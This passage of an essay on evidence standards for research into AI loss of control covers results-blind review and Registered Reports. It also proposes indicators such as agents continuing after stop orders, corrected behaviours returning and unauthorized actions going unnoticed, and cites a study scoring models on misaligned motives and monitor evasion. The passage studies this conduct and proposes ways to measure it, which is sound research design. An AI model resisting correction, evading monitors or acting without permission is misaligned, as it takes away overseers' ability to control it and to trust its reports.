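| Clearly defined concepts | Only if the author chooses one definition of superintelligence and one of loss of control |
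| A stated mechanism | Largely: training can produce unintended aims, and almost any aim gives a system a reason to resist correction |
| Realistic assumptions | Disputed: experts disagree about whether advanced systems will have goals of their own |
| Predictions that could prove false | Rarely: few authors say which results would count against them |
| Boundary conditions | Rarely: authors seldom say which training methods or safeguards would prevent the outcome |

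The argument has a better mechanism than the domino theory did, but most versions would not yet meet the standard. An author could fill most of the gaps without citing a past case. Emery-Xu and his co-authors already define their terms and state when the results of their race model hold, although Mearsheimer and Walt might ask whether governments can obtain safety in the way the model assumes.

### Change what referees test

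An author who has no past case to study can still say what researchers should observe in the next few years if the theory is true. The theory would rest on conditions, such as developers continuing to train AI systems as they do now. Referees would judge the reasoning and the predicted observations, and other researchers could check the predictions later.

Political scientists have already tried results-blind review, in which authors remove the results from a manuscript and referees decide whether the question and the design deserve publication. *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial at the journal *Comparative Political Studies*, which received 19 such manuscripts and accepted three. The referees paid most attention to whether the theory was consistent and the subject important, and had no patience with long lists of vague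 hypotheses. Both authors and referees struggled to say what a null finding would mean. The trial had no comparison group, so it could not show whether ordinary review would have gone differently.

Historical research fits the procedure less easily. The editors of the trial wrote in Social Science Space that they had expected few submissions based on cases and thought such work might be impossible to register in advance. Almost all the submissions they received were experiments or statistical comparisons. But *Pre-registration and Results-Free Review in Observational and Qualitative Research* argues that much qualitative work could be registered credibly. For example, a historian who has not yet consulted an archive can write down what they expect the documents to contain.

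Any review of a prediction about AI in 2029 is results-blind, because there are no results yet. The author can still follow the requirements that journals set for results-blind review. The *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*'s *Author Instructions* ask authors who choose this kind of review to show that their study is precise enough and to explain how they would interpret different results. An author who had to explain this could not treat every outcome as a sign of danger.

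Indicators are useful only if they predict something. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 AI models on misaligned motives, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. It multiplied the three scores, on the reasoning that control is at risk only when all three are present. A model that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.064 overall, about half the 0.125 that a model scoring 0.5 on each would get.

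Huang and colleagues then ran 400 simulated cases in which a model failed if it carried out a harmful objective without the monitor noticing. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.84 with their failure rates. With only 13 models, however, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.54 and 0.95. They also built each simulation from the same elements as the score, so some agreement was likely. A harder test would be to publish predictions for models that do not exist yet.

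### Three indicators for one claim

Suppose an author makes this claim: "If developers keep training AI agents mainly by rewarding results, they will find it harder to correct those agents as the agents become more capable." A rival theory says that correction will become easier, because better models follow instructions better and developers' tools improve. The author could name three indicators in 2027 and check them at the end of 2029:

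| Indicator | How to measure it | What could mislead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| How often agents carry on after an order to stop | Outside testers interrupt each new model during realistic tasks | The model may recognize the test |
| How often a corrected behavior returns | Developers retrain a model against a behavior that the testers chose, and the testers look for it in new situations | Developers may guess which situations the testers will use |
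| How long unauthorized actions go unnoticed | Companies report when an agent acted without permission in real use and when staff found out | Companies may leave cases out, and better monitoring may uncover old ones |

The author would also have to say what counts as a rise. One possible rule is that an increase of at least half supports the claim, no increase counts against it, and anything in between is inconclusive. The number of trials also matters, because a rise from 4% to 6% on the first indicator could easily be due to chance with 500 trials per model, but probably not with 2,000.

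Suppose each indicator has a 70% chance of rising if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, and for simplicity ignore inconclusive results. A scholar who is initially 30% confident in the claim would end at 84% if all three rose, 50% if two did, 16% if one did and 3% if none did. These figures assume that the indicators are independent, which they probably aren't, since one change in training could affect all three. The scholar's confidence should therefore move less.

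Agents' working conditions may also change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a harmful tendency, and an environment that gives the system an opportunity. If companies gave their agents fewer permissions, unauthorized actions might become rarer even if the models were no easier to correct. The author would have to record such changes.

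These indicators concern fairly mild events. *Signals in the Noise* describes a scale from the AI safety organization Apollo Research with three levels: deviation, which causes limited harm; bounded loss of control, which is severe and hard to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent. Most of the evidence here would be about deviation. The author would need a separate argument to extend it to a superintelligence that nobody can stop. Without one, a referee could fairly ask the author to limit the title to what the evidence covers.

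### Formats that journals already offer

An author could submit a paper on a technology without precedent as a theory article to *International Security* or *Security Studies*, which already accept untested theories. Journals and blogs also host forums where scholars respond to one another, as Reiter did to Mearsheimer and Walt.

General political science journals have recently added other options. APSR's *Notes from the Editors* (2025) announced five tracks, including Registered Reports. Authors on this track submit a research plan before analyzing any data, and if referees find it promising, the journal agrees to publish the study as long as the authors follow the plan closely. An author could use this track for experiments on current AI models or a survey of officials. Papers on the Synthesis track review the research on an important question, such as whether AI systems resist correction.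 The track for replications and reappraisals accepts papers that bring new data to a question from an earlier article, so it might suit someone who wants to check in 2029 a prediction made in 2027.

The *Journal of Politics* now also accepts Registered Reports. Its *Official start of Registered Reports* predicts that they will show mixed and null results more often, but notes that a 2016 competition offering to accept election studies in advance attracted little interest. The *Japanese Journal of Political Science* (2019) offers results-blind review as an option for research notes. Outside political science, Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines* reports that *Nature* now considers plans for large-scale data collection and comparisons of methods as well as hypothesis tests.

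An IR journal could also take the smaller step of adopting Registered Revisions, which the Center for Open Science is testing in *The Registered Revisions Project*. When referees want new data or analyses, authors write a plan for obtaining them. If the journal approves the plan, it accepts the paper in principle before anyone knows the results. A referee who found a manuscript on AI convincing but short of evidence could ask for a specific test without making publication depend on an alarming result.

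The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS), which the same Dan Reiter now edits with Adam Berinsky, made a narrower change in May 2026. *Pre-Analysis Plans (PAP) Policy Change* (Reiter and Berinsky 2026) requires authors to note clearly any difference between an article and its registered plan. The journal still does not require authors to register a plan or to follow one strictly. A similar rule for predictions about AI would let authors revise an indicator that had become obsolete, as long as they told readers.

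### Do higher stakes justify a lower bar?

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence leads governments to neglect harms without precedent. They give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes were weak reassurance, since Laplace's rule would still give the next flight a 1 in 11 chance of failure, or about 9%. But although no shuttle had exploded before, the engineers who opposed the launch had evidence of how one might. They had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and suspected that cold weather made the damage worse.

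For governments, a low probability can be reason enough to act. A precaution is worth its cost when

p × r × L > C

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *r* is the share of that risk which the precaution removes, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of the precaution. Suppose loss of control would cost $10 trillion and has a probability of 1%. A reporting rule that costs $1 billion and removes a twentieth of the risk saves an expected $5 billion, so it is worth having. A halt to AI development that costs $1.5 trillion and removes half the risk saves an expected $50 billion, so it is not. The reporting rule pays for itself at any probability above 0.2%, and the halt only above 30%.

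The official who adopts the reporting rule still believes that loss of control has only a 1% chance of happening. If the loss were a hundred times larger, the halt would be justified at any probability above 0.3%, but the event would be no more likely. The method is therefore easy to abuse, as Cremer and Kemp warn, because an author can justify a policy just by imagining a larger loss.

Casper and colleagues draw a similar line between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and they accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone these rules. Process rules, such as requirements to register models or report incidents, are usually much less burdensome and help governments learn about the risks, so Casper and colleagues consider a lack of evidence a reason to adopt them. On substantive rules, they are closer to their opponents than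 their title suggests. The 2024 call for evidence-based policy that they criticize applies a high standard of evidence to "highly committal" policies. Bengio and colleagues describe the same choice as an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may become stuck with ineffective measures, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

When a journal publishes an article, it tells readers that the argument supports the conclusion; it does not choose a precaution. The size of the danger has no effect on whether the argument supports the conclusion. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot ignore the stakes altogether, because anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to decide how much evidence is enough, and this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report a probability and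 leave the decision to others.

Jeffrey's answer suits manuscripts on AI. If an author puts the probability of loss of control at between 1% and 5% and explains why, officials can use the estimate and referees can check the reasoning. A claim that it will happen needs far better evidence, however terrible the event would be. The stakes can still affect which subjects editors give space to, since a small advance on a grave question may be worth more than a large one on a trivial question.

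Governments can also help authors meet the journals' standard. If AI companies had to report incidents promptly, with the dates when each unauthorized action occurred and when staff discovered it, researchers could calculate the third indicator above from public records.
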